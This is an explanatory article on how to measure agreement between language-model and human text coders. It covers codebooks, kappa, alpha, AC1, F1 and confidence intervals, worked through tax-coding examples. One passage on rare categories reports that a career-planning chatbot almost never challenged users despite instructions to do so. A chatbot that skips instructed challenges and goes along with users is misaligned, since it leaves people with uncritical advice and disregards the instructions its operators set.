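# Measuring how reliably language models code text against human coders

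## Text coding, codebooks and the comparison of coders

Text coding, or annotation, means assigning a category or score to all or part of a text under written rules. Social scientists use it to turn documents into data they can count. For example, a political scientist who wants to know whether parties talk about taxes more often before elections might split several thousand speeches into passages and code each passage as one if it mentions taxes and zero if it doesn't. The study's claims about taxes and elections would all depend on those codes.

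A coder is whoever assigns labels to the texts. For most of the history of text coding, coders were people, often students or research assistants. Language models now do much of this work, and researchers test them the way they already tested people, by giving the same texts to two coders who cannot consult each other and measuring how often their labels match. Much of the research on model coding examines whether a model's labels match a person's as often as a second person's would.

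Labels can have more than two values. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a task in which coders score how specific a student's weekly study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A plan to prepare for Friday's tutorial by reading all the materials scores 1, and one to prepare by reading the five articles assigned on the course site scores 2.

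### What a codebook contains

The tax question needs coding rules, even though it looks simple. One speaker promises "another two pence on every litre of fuel", which describes a tax without using the word. Another calls the winter "taxing for our nurses", which has nothing to do with taxation. Two sensible readers could also disagree about whether tariffs, social security contributions and passport fees count as taxes.

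A codebook is a document that settles such cases in advance. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a standard layout that both people and models can use: a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what belongs and what does not, and examples of each. An invented codebook for the tax question might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | TAX |
| Definition | The passage refers to a compulsory payment to a government. |
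| Clarification | Count duties, levies and tariffs, even where the word "tax" does not appear. |
| Negative clarification | Do not count fees for a particular service, or figurative uses of the word. |
| Positive example | "They want another two pence on every litre of fuel." |
| Negative example | "A new passport now costs ninety pounds." |

Real codebooks are longer. Of the three that Halterman and Keith restructured, the shortest has about 600 words for eight types of protest event, and the longest has about 3,900 words for 142 categories of statement in party manifestos. Some of the text explains how to tell similar categories apart. In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, a violent clash between two crowds is a riot, while a crowd that fights the police counts as a violent political demonstration. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses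 a scheme for news events that codes an activist's hunger strike as a threat when it is announced, a protest when it is carried out, and yielding when it ends after negotiations, so a coder who relies only on the words "hunger strike" will get two of the three wrong.

A model receives the codebook as part of its prompt, the full set of instructions, which also specifies the answer format and sometimes includes directions to reason step by step. Many researchers have left out the codebook and given the model only the label. The model then relies on the meaning it learned in training, and for a label such as "tax", that meaning may or may not include tariffs.

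### Why several people code the same texts

Suppose Anna counts tariffs as taxes and Ben does not, and neither knows they differ. If Anna codes the speeches from the 2010s and Ben codes those from the 2020s, the data will falsely show a fall in talk about taxes. The mistake would not be visible in the finished column of ones and zeros, so the researcher can find it only by having Anna and Ben code some of the same passages and comparing their answers.

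Researchers therefore report agreement before they ask anyone to trust the labels. Usually, two or more people code a common sample, and if they agree well enough, the team goes on to a much larger set of texts, often with a single coder for each. Agreement on the sample is then the only evidence that it does not matter who coded which passage. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether the data reflect properties of the texts on which other people could also agree, or the idiosyncrasies of the coders. They note that journals typically require numerical evidence on this question.

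For the evidence to count, Hayes and Krippendorff require that all coders follow the same instructions, that they work separately, that the sample be random or close to it, and that similar coders could be found elsewhere. The last condition fails if only Anna and her closest collaborator can apply the codebook consistently, because the rules are then in their heads and not in the document. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, adds that coders who discuss how to read the instructions, or who settle doubtful cases by consensus, produce deceptively high agreement, because the figure no longer shows what a new coder would do with the written rules alone.

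After coding independently, coders can discuss the passages on which they differed and settle each one, a step known as adjudication. This produces a consensus label, a single label for each text that represents several human judgements. A majority vote or a ruling by a senior researcher can also produce one. The agreement figure has to come from the labels coders assigned before the discussion.

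The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two coders gave the same answer. This share can be very high when nearly every passage is a "no", so researchers usually add a chance-corrected coefficient such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two measures can differ widely. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from a published study for the concept "taxes", working separately from one codebook without training or discussion. Pairs of coders gave the same label 93.3% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.745.

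### Reliability, stability, accuracy and validity

Four different things can be good or bad about a set of labels, and writers on model coding often run them together.

Reliability here mainly means that other coders who follow the same rules would assign the same label. Anna marks the fuel passage "yes", and Ben, working separately with the same codebook, does too. Krippendorff calls this replicability and uses reliability as the broader term.

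Stability means that the same coder would assign the same label to the same passage again. If Anna codes the fuel passage "yes" in March and "no" in May, her coding is unstable. Stability is weaker evidence than agreement between coders, since Anna might consistently apply a rule about tariffs that other coders don't share.

Accuracy means that the label matches a reference. If a panel of tax lawyers has ruled that the fuel passage mentions a tax, Anna's "yes" is accurate. Krippendorff ranks accuracy above replicability as evidence but points out that trusted references rarely exist, and that there is little left to code where they do. In practice the reference is usually a set of consensus labels from people. Fang and colleagues warn that even carefully made reference labels contain errors, which are then counted as errors by the model. The reference labels can also come from models. Haman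 (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research, keeping only posts to which three large models had all given the same label, and then checked every label by hand. A score on that benchmark therefore measures agreement with three models on posts where those models agreed with each other.

Validity means that the label captures the concept the researcher has in mind. A codebook could define a mention of taxes as any passage that contains the letters "tax". Anna, Ben and a ten-line computer program would then agree on every passage, today and next year, but they would all miss the passage about fuel duty and wrongly count the one about tired nurses. Nakamura and colleagues describe a standing tension in which mechanical rules are easy to replicate but tend to lose the concept, while rules that leave more to the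 reader's judgement can stay closer to the concept but lead to less agreement.

Often a concept has no single correct definition. Halterman and Keith compare two projects that both record protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks crowds in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in the news, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. Labelling a rally in favour of a president as a "protest" would be valid in the first project and invalid in the second, however many coders agreed on the label.

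The usual view of how reliability relates to validity comes from measurement in general. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, compares a mercury thermometer that is consistent to within 0.1°C with an infrared one that is consistent to within 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but it could still read two degrees too high every time. For coding, Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, conclude that reliability is necessary for showing validity but does not guarantee it. If coders contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the data, but two observers who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. Shared prejudice deserves more attention when one of the observers is a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

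### The comparisons between coders

When a model codes text alongside human coders, a researcher can compare the labels in five ways, and a report of "92% agreement" could refer to any of them unless it specifies which.

| Comparison | With the tax passages | What the figure bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | Anna's labels against Ben's | Reliability of the codebook in human hands |
| Model with human | The model's labels against Anna's, then against Ben's | Whether the model codes as another person would |
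| Model with consensus label | The model's labels against those Anna and Ben settled on together | Accuracy, with the consensus as the reference |
| Model with model | One model's labels against another's | Whether different models apply the rules alike |
| Model with itself | The same model's labels from two runs | Stability |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. Anna and Ben each made mistakes that they corrected in discussion, so a model may match the consensus more often than it matches either of them. A figure from the third row is therefore not comparable with one from the first.

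Haman treats a model coder as a particular model version together with a prompt and sampling settings, which govern how much randomness enters the output. Changing any of these in effect creates a different coder. The last row therefore covers more than repeating a run under identical conditions. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) examines whether a model's labels stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, a form of stability with no close counterpart in ordinary work with human coders.

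Nakamura and colleagues list three possible explanations when the model and Anna disagree about a passage: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rule allow more than one defensible answer. Human–human agreement helps to separate them, because if Anna and Ben also disagree about the passage, the model's disagreement with Anna is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### From word lists to model coders

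Researchers have tried to automate coding since at least 1966, when early computer-assisted content analysis counted words from fixed lists. Such lists are transparent and give the same result every time, but they miscode words whose meaning depends on context. For example, a standard dictionary classed "tax", "cost" and "crude" as negative words, which made little sense in company reports, where tax is a routine entry and crude is a kind of oil. Supervised classifiers, which came next, learn a category from texts people have already labelled. They adapt better to the material but need many labelled examples, and the rare categories that most interest social scientists seldom have enough.

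Language models removed the need for labelled examples, since a researcher could give them the codebook instead. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made the idea famous, though the model it tested, GPT-3.5, is now outdated. Trained political science students, crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT all received the same instructions for coding 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks ranged from deciding whether a text was relevant to choosing among fourteen ways of framing a policy. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

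Accuracy here meant matching the trained students' label, and it was measured only on texts that two of them had labelled the same way. This excludes the texts the students found hardest. Because the students supplied the reference labels, they have no accuracy score of their own, so the result shows that the model beat crowd workers but not whether it could have replaced a student. On the relevance questions, which are yes-or-no questions like the tax question, the model scored between 59% and 83%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The lowest score was on tweets posted in 2023. Many of these were about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt had no example of such a case.

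The paper's other main finding was that ChatGPT's "intercoder agreement" exceeded that of the trained students. Agreement averaged 56% for crowd workers, 79% for the students, and 91% or 97% for ChatGPT, depending on its randomness setting. The human figures compare two different coders, but the ChatGPT figures compare two runs of one model. They therefore measure the model's stability, and a model that answered "no" to every passage would score 100%.

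Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, studied deductive coding, in which the categories are set before coding starts rather than drawn from the texts. They kept the traditional two-coder procedure but used GPT-3.5 as the second coder. They then compared human–model agreement with human–human agreement on four public data sets, including Donald Trump's tweets and paragraphs that dispute climate science. The model often reached levels of agreement comparable to those of human coders, though for some categories its codes appeared to be guesses.

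Both studies are out of date as guides to what models can do. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 79.6% of the reference labels on the half of Haman's benchmark that has equal numbers of posts in each category. The best inexpensive models of September 2025 matched 97% to 99% on the whole benchmark, which includes 500 sarcastic posts that Haman selected because GPT-3.5 Turbo got them wrong.

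## How agreement coefficients are computed

Suppose Anna and Ben separately code the same 100 passages for mentions of taxes. Both answer yes on 20 passages and no on 60. Anna alone answers yes on 15, and Ben alone on 5.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Anna: no | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The share of matching labels, called percent agreement or observed agreement (Aₒ), is (20 + 60) / 100 = 0.80.

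Some of these matches would occur even if neither coder had read the passages. Two coders who choose between two categories by coin toss match half the time, and two who pick at random among three match a third of the time. Chance matches are also more common when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio describe a task in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two coders who assigned categories at random in those proportions would match on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so coders who agreed on 90% would have done slightly worse than chance.

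Most chance-corrected coefficients share one formula, in which Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the coders' observed agreement minus chance agreement, and the denominator is perfect agreement minus chance agreement. A negative value means the coders agreed less often than expected by chance. Anna and Ben's Aₒ is 0.80 for every coefficient, so the coefficients differ almost entirely in how they calculate Aₑ.

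### Estimating chance agreement

Cohen's κ, from 1960, estimates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Anna answered yes on 35% of passages and Ben on 25%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of passages and no on 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75%. Aₑ is therefore 0.575, and κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53.

Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two coders' labels. Of the 200 labels, 60 (30%) were yes, so Aₑ is 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58, and pi is 0.52.

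A simpler coefficient treats every category as equally likely, so Aₑ is one divided by the number of categories. Researchers have reinvented it several times, under names that include S and the G-index. With two categories, it equals PABAK, the "prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa". Anna and Ben score (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

Gwet's AC1 (2008) uses the same pooled frequencies as pi but combines them differently. With two categories, Aₑ = 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yes labels. That gives 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42 and an AC1 of 0.66. With K categories, Aₑ is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by K − 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that Aₑ can never exceed 0.5.

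| Coefficient | Assumption about chance | Aₑ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, G-index, PABAK | All categories are equally likely | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi | Both coders share one set of label frequencies | 0.580 | 0.52 |
| Cohen's κ | Each coder has separate label frequencies | 0.575 | 0.53 |
| Krippendorff's α | As for pi, with a correction for small samples | 0.578 | 0.53 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Chance agreement shrinks as one category comes to dominate | 0.420 | 0.66 |

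The gap between κ and pi depends on how differently the two coders use the categories. If Anna and Ben had split their 20 disagreements evenly, ten each way, both coefficients would be 0.524. If all 20 had been passages where only Anna said yes, pi would still be 0.524, but κ would rise to 0.545. Hayes and Krippendorff object to κ because it rises when one coder systematically says yes more often than the other, a difference they see as evidence that the coding is unreliable.

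κ estimates chance agreement for the two people who did the coding, while pi and α estimate it for any two coders who might have done it. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pi or α for measuring reliability, where the result has to hold for other coders too. They see a use for κ in judging whether agreed labels are right. For example, a recommendation to buy a stock deserves more confidence when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than when it comes from two optimists. κ and pi seldom differ by much. A model that labels many more passages as being about taxes than people do will score slightly higher on κ than on pi.

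Fleiss's κ extends the calculation to more than two coders. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's κ. Many papers that report "kappa" for several coders have computed Fleiss's coefficient. For each text, it takes the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders say yes and one says no, one pair in three agrees, so the text scores 0.33. Aₒ is the average of these scores, and Aₑ is calculated from the category frequencies pooled across all coders.

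For example, three coders label 100 passages. All three say yes on 15 and no on 55. The other 30 split two to one, half with a yes majority and half with a no majority. Aₒ is (70 × 1 + 30 × 0.33) / 100 = 0.80. The share of yes labels is again 30%, so Aₑ is 0.58 and Fleiss's κ is 0.52, the same as pi for Anna and Ben. The three coders were unanimous on only 70 passages, but adding a coder does not in itself lower the coefficient, because it is calculated from agreement between pairs of coders.

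### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's α counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) derives both from a table of coincidences, which counts pairs of labels without recording who gave them. Each passage adds two pairs, one in each order, so a passage that Anna coded yes and Ben coded no adds one yes–no pair and one no–yes pair. The 20 passages that both coded yes add 40 yes–yes pairs.

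| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

For two categories and no missing labels, the formula reduces to α = 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁), where n is the total number of labels, o is the count in one of the two mismatching cells, and n₀ and n₁ are the totals for the two categories. For Anna and Ben, α = 1 − 199 × 20 / (140 × 60) = 0.53.

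The n − 1 is the small-sample correction that separates α from pi. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, shows in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that the correction has the same effect as raising observed agreement slightly. With 100 texts, the increase is from 0.800 to 0.801, which hardly matters. Gwet doubts that anyone has demonstrated a need for the correction.

The table of coincidences can also include texts that some coders skipped. If m coders labelled a text, each ordered pair of their labels counts as 1/(m − 1), so the text adds m to the total. Three coders who all say yes contribute six matching pairs worth one half each. A text with only one label has no pairs and is left out. Including partly labelled texts is useful when several human coders each label an overlapping part of the sample and a model labels all of it.

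### Rare categories

The coefficients diverge much more when one category is rare. Suppose Anna and Ben now code 100 passages for mentions of inheritance tax.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Anna: no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Observed agreement has risen from 0.80 to 0.90, but κ has fallen from 0.53 to 0.23. Each coder now says no on 93% of passages, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. The coders' agreement is 0.03 above chance, out of a possible 0.13, and κ is the ratio of the two. Scott's pi is also 0.23 and α is 0.24, but PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

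This is the prevalence effect, which some writers call the kappa paradox. A milder form explains the gap Nakamura and colleagues found between raw agreement and α for "taxes". Their two values are consistent with a yes-or-no category that coders assigned to about 16% of texts.

The argument for AC1 and PABAK is that κ can fall even when coders are just as accurate. Suppose two coders judge whether passages mention taxes. Each correctly labels 95% of the passages that do and 95% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of passages however common mentions of taxes are, but their κ is 0.81 if half the passages mention taxes and 0.45 if 5% do.

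Gwet's deeper objection, in the AgreeStat chapter, is to how κ and pi define chance agreement. Two coders agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. Coders who read a passage about road repairs and correctly say that it does not mention inheritance tax are not guessing, yet the formula for κ treats most of their agreement as expected by chance. Competent coders' labels are not independent, so multiplying the two coders' frequencies for a label does not give the probability that they agree on it.

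Supporters of AC1 also cite *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. Gwet co-wrote the paper. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, summarises the result as showing that AC1 was more reliable, especially for rare disorders. But a coefficient that stays high for a rare category is better only if coders really do code that category well.

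Artstein and Poesio argue that the low κ is correct. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when nearly everything is a no, coders can agree almost all the time without being able to do so. They show this with some algebra. Let δ be the share of texts that both coders put in the rare category, and let ε be the share that each coder alone puts there. Then

κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

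For inheritance tax, δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, so κ = 0.286 − 0.054 = 0.23. The first term is the chance that Ben says yes to a passage given that Anna did, so when one coder finds a mention of inheritance tax, the other finds it there less than a third of the time. The second term is small whenever the category is rare.

For the coders who are 95% accurate, 95% of yes labels are correct when half the passages mention taxes, but only half are correct when 5% of passages do. In the second case, the few true mentions are mixed with an equal number of false alarms from the many other passages. The drop in κ from 0.81 to 0.45 reflects this real decline in how often a yes label is correct, whereas AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

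Artstein gives the extreme example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to passages that rename a gene. If two coders each marked 200 of these words and symbols, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Their κ would be about −0.01, but their AC1 would be 0.98, even though they agreed on no instance of what they were looking for. PABAK has a similar weakness, because with two categories it equals 2Aₒ − 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale.

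Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) met this problem in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a study of conversations between a chatbot and people planning their careers. Two people coded 100 of the chatbot's turns for nine kinds of conversational move. For "challenge", where the chatbot raises a doubt the person has not raised, κ was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.86. They reported PABAK because κ is known to behave poorly with rare codes, where it can be low even when coders agree on most turns.

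The two figures imply that the coders agreed on 93 turns. They are consistent with one coder finding nine challenges and the other finding only two of those nine. One of the study's main findings is that the chatbot almost never challenged people, although its instructions told it to. The coders mostly agreed on which turns contained no challenge, which gives that finding some support. An analysis of what happens after a challenge would have much weaker support, because the coders mostly disagreed about which turns were challenges.

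Two shared yeses are very little evidence, whichever coefficient a researcher uses. A larger sample helps. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's advice that each category should occur often enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a category that each coder uses 7% of the time, this requires about 1,020 texts. Publishing the four counts also helps, because readers can compute any coefficient from them.

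### Ordered categories and ratings

The coefficients so far count every disagreement the same, which is a poor fit for ordered scales, such as the 0 to 2 scores for how specific a student's study goal is. Two coders who score a goal 0 and 2 disagree more than two who score it 1 and 2.

α handles this with a distance function, which assigns a size to each possible disagreement before the formula compares observed with expected disagreement. Krippendorff defines several.

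- For nominal data, whose categories have no order, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they do not.
- For interval data, whose steps are of equal size, it is the squared difference. A disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2.
- For ordinal data, which have an order but no fixed step size, it depends on how many labels lie between the two ranks. Add up all the labels from one rank to the other, subtract half of those at the two end ranks, and square the result.

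Krippendorff's worked example has four coders, twelve texts, a scale from 1 to 5 and several missing labels. The coders used rank 1 nine times and rank 2 thirteen times, so the ordinal distance between those ranks is (22 − 11)² = 121. They used rank 4 five times and rank 5 three times, so the distance between those ranks is (8 − 4)² = 16. The first distance is larger because confusing two heavily used ranks moves a text past more of the other texts. The same labels give an α of 0.743 as nominal data, 0.815 as ordinal data and 0.849 as interval data, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring values.

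The difference can be larger. In data reported by Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser to likely winner. The ordinal α was 0.76 and the nominal α was 0.48. A researcher should therefore choose the distance function based on what the scale means, before seeing which one gives the highest α.

Weighted κ measures agreement between two coders as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement, where expected disagreement is based on each coder's own label frequencies. The weights are usually linear (the number of steps between two scores) or quadratic (the square of that number).

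| | Ben: 0 | Ben: 1 | Ben: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 0 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Anna: 1 | 6 | 24 | 5 |
| Anna: 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 74 of the 100 goals, and ordinary κ is 0.61. With quadratic weights, the 24 one-step disagreements count 1 each and the two two-step disagreements count 4 each, for an average of 0.32 per goal. The average expected by chance is 1.25, so weighted κ is 1 − 0.32 / 1.25 = 0.74. With linear weights, it is 0.67. If a paper reports only "weighted kappa", readers can't tell whether it used quadratic or linear weights.

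Researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, for ratings that behave like measurements. It divides the variation in scores into parts that come from real differences between texts, from some coders being more generous than others, and a remainder. The absolute-agreement version for a single coder, ICC(A,1), is the first part as a share of the total. If the three parts are 6, 1 and 3, ICC(A,1) is 6 / 10 = 0.60. An ordinary correlation is unsuitable because it ignores differences in generosity. If Ben always scored one point above Anna, their scores would correlate perfectly even though they never agreed. Interval α for two coders is also a form of intraclass correlation, according to Hayes and Krippendorff.

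Averaging several coders' scores reduces the noise, and the ICC has a separate version for averages. With three coders, the second and third parts shrink to a third of their size, and ICC(A,3) is 6 / (6 + 4/3) = 0.82. The two versions give different values for the same coders, so a reader has to check whether a reported ICC describes one coder or an average.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), three researchers and GPT-5.4 each rated 60 sequences of prompts, from 0 to 3, for how clearly the user had stated a goal and divided up the task. The study used quadratic weighted κ for every pair of coders, ICC(A,1) for the model against the average of the three researchers, and ICC(A,3) for the reliability of that average. Of these measures, only κ treats the model the same way as each human coder.

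### Texts with several codes

A passage can need several codes at once, such as taxes, schools and immigration. The most common solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question and compute a coefficient for each. Nepal and colleagues did this for conversational moves because the average turn contained 2.8 of them. Separate coefficients show which codes have low agreement, which an overall figure would hide, but this method turns one task into many, some with very few positive cases.

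The alternative is to treat the whole set of codes as a single label and compute α with a distance function for sets. If Anna assigns taxes and schools and Ben assigns only taxes, the nominal distance between their labels is 1, as if they had nothing in common. A distance based on the share of codes in common would be 0.5, because they share one of the two codes they used between them. Artstein and Poesio warn that there are several defensible ways to measure the distance between sets, and that each gives a different α for the same data, which makes the results hard to interpret. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* offers mvn-Alpha, a program for texts with multiple codes.

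### F1 and the recovery of a reference

Computer scientists more often evaluate a model with F1, which combines two other measures. Treat Anna's labels as the reference and Ben's as the output of a model. Ben said yes to 25 of the original tax passages, and Anna agreed on 20 of them, so his precision is 20 / 25 = 0.80. Anna said yes to 35, of which Ben found 20, so his recall is 20 / 35 = 0.57. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

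F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

These measures treat Anna's labels as correct, so the 15 passages that only she marked count as Ben's omissions, though they could equally be her false alarms. If Ben's labels become the reference, precision and recall swap values and F1 stays at 0.67, but the disagreements now count as Anna's mistakes, and the table doesn't show which coder is right.

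F1 also has no fixed value for chance-level coding. A model that codes every passage as yes gets an F1 of 0.46 and a κ of 0 against a reference with 30 yeses in 100 passages. F1 for a single category leaves out the passages that both coders rejected, so it is close to κ when the category is rare but behaves differently when the category is common. In the inheritance tax example, F1 is 4 / 14 = 0.286, which equals the first term in Artstein and Poesio's formula for κ.

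F1 is therefore suitable for comparing a model with consensus labels that researchers have good reason to trust. It is less suitable for testing whether a model agrees with Anna as well as Ben does, because neither coder's labels have more authority than the other's.

### Confidence intervals

Every coefficient is computed from a sample of texts, and a different sample would have given a different value. The bootstrap estimates how much the value would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the original one.

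1. Put the 100 passages in a list, each with all its labels attached.
2. Draw 100 passages at random from the list with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Compute the coefficient for the new sample.
4. Repeat the draw a few thousand times.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is a 95% confidence interval.

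For the first tax table, κ is 0.53 and the interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.70. For inheritance tax, κ is 0.23 and the interval runs from just below zero to about 0.55. About one draw in eight contains neither of the two passages that both coders marked yes, and κ is then slightly negative. Halving the width of such intervals requires about four times as many texts.

Texts from the same source should be drawn together. Passages from one speech are likely to be similar, so a researcher who has split speeches into passages should draw whole speeches. Kewenig and colleagues likewise drew writers instead of essays, 2,000 times, for a set of essays in which some writers had contributed more than one.

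The procedure that Hayes and Krippendorff describe for α draws pairs of labels instead of whole texts, and they see little benefit in going beyond 10,000 draws. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, recommends a jackknife, which recomputes α while leaving out one part of the data at a time, and reports that it gives much better intervals than the usual bootstrap. None of these intervals covers the uncertainty from the choice of coders, because drawing more passages that Anna and Ben both coded will not reveal whether the two happen to be unusually alike.

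Some papers report that a coefficient is significantly greater than zero. This is a very weak test because it rules out only random labelling by the coders. Testing whether model–human agreement differs from human–human agreement requires a separate calculation of an interval for the difference between the two coefficients.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient by a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 indicate slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

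Content analysts usually follow a stricter rule from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, which treats values above 0.80 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.80 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio recount that the rule spread to computational linguistics through a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta, although Krippendorff had been very cautious about the lower figure. By 2004 he called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Halpin cites other authorities who ask for 0.80 to 0.90, or for 0.80 on at least 95% of the codes. Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding how much agreement is adequate is "little more than a black art".

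A fixed pass mark ignores several things that affect the coefficient. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement on the inheritance tax labels is "fair" by κ and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply that scale to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with those of κ. κ also depends on the number of categories. Two coders who each choose the right category 85% of the time, and make independent errors, have a κ of 0.49 with two equally common categories and about 0.69 with ten.

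Sampling error can also determine whether a study meets a reliability threshold. The α of 0.76 that Hayes and Krippendorff report for the newspaper articles has a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81, which includes 0.80. They suggest choosing a minimum in advance, based on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, and then using the bootstrap to estimate the probability that the true α is below it. In their example, that probability is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

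Two studies with the same coefficient can also have very different problems. In simulations that Artstein and Poesio discuss, Dennis Reidsma and Carletta found that agreement was a poor guide to whether a machine-learning system could learn from a set of labels. Random mistakes did little damage even when there were many, while systematic disagreements were harmful even when agreement was high. The same distinction matters when the labels are used in a statistical analysis. If Ben overlooks tax passages at random, real differences between parties will be harder to detect, but if he overlooks them mainly in one party's speeches, the analysis can show a difference that does not exist.

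The agreement between human coders on the same texts with the same codebook is a more informative standard for a model coder than a fixed threshold. A κ of 0.60 between a model and Anna would be disappointing if Anna and Ben reached 0.85, but hard to improve on if they reached 0.58.

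## What human–human agreement measures

Anna and Ben's agreement depends on the codebook, but also on whether they are tax specialists or strangers hired online, whether they have practised together, and whether the researcher computes their κ before or after someone settles their disagreements. Each choice gives a different figure, and a model that reaches one may fall well short of another.

### Who the coders are and how they prepared

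Even with the same coders, agreement varies greatly between concepts. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science, coded samples from 14 published studies. Their α was 0.87 for negative campaigning, 0.41 for gun control and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For emotive rhetoric, pairs of coders gave the same label only 53% of the time. Human agreement on one concept therefore can't be used to estimate agreement on another.

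The coders' background matters too. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues gave outsourced coders and several models five tasks on Spanish news articles, from picking out named entities to recognising subtle political criticism. The models matched expert labels more often than the outsourced coders did, particularly on tasks that required a close understanding of context. This supports using models in place of those coders, but it doesn't show whether a model matches one expert as often as a second expert would. Crowd workers are a similarly easy benchmark, and in the 14-study replication they agreed with the three students much less than recent models did.

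Coders agree more after practicing together. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of 153 papers on language models in human–computer interaction, describes a typical process. Three researchers coded ten papers independently, discussed and updated the codebook, and repeated this for four rounds. Their final α was between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on the question. They then divided up the remaining papers and each coded a share alone. The α is good evidence that those three people would code alike, which is what the review needed, but not that a newcomer would code the same way.

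*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to using α, advises teams not to replace coders while they are still revising a codebook, because newcomers may not share the team's understanding of it. A model given only the written codebook is in the same position.

Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, skipped all preparation so that people and models would have the same information. They accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. To check whether their own coding was reasonable, they compared their labels with the original coders' labels for three studies and with specialists' labels for two. They found no systematic evidence that they disagreed with these outsiders more than with each other.

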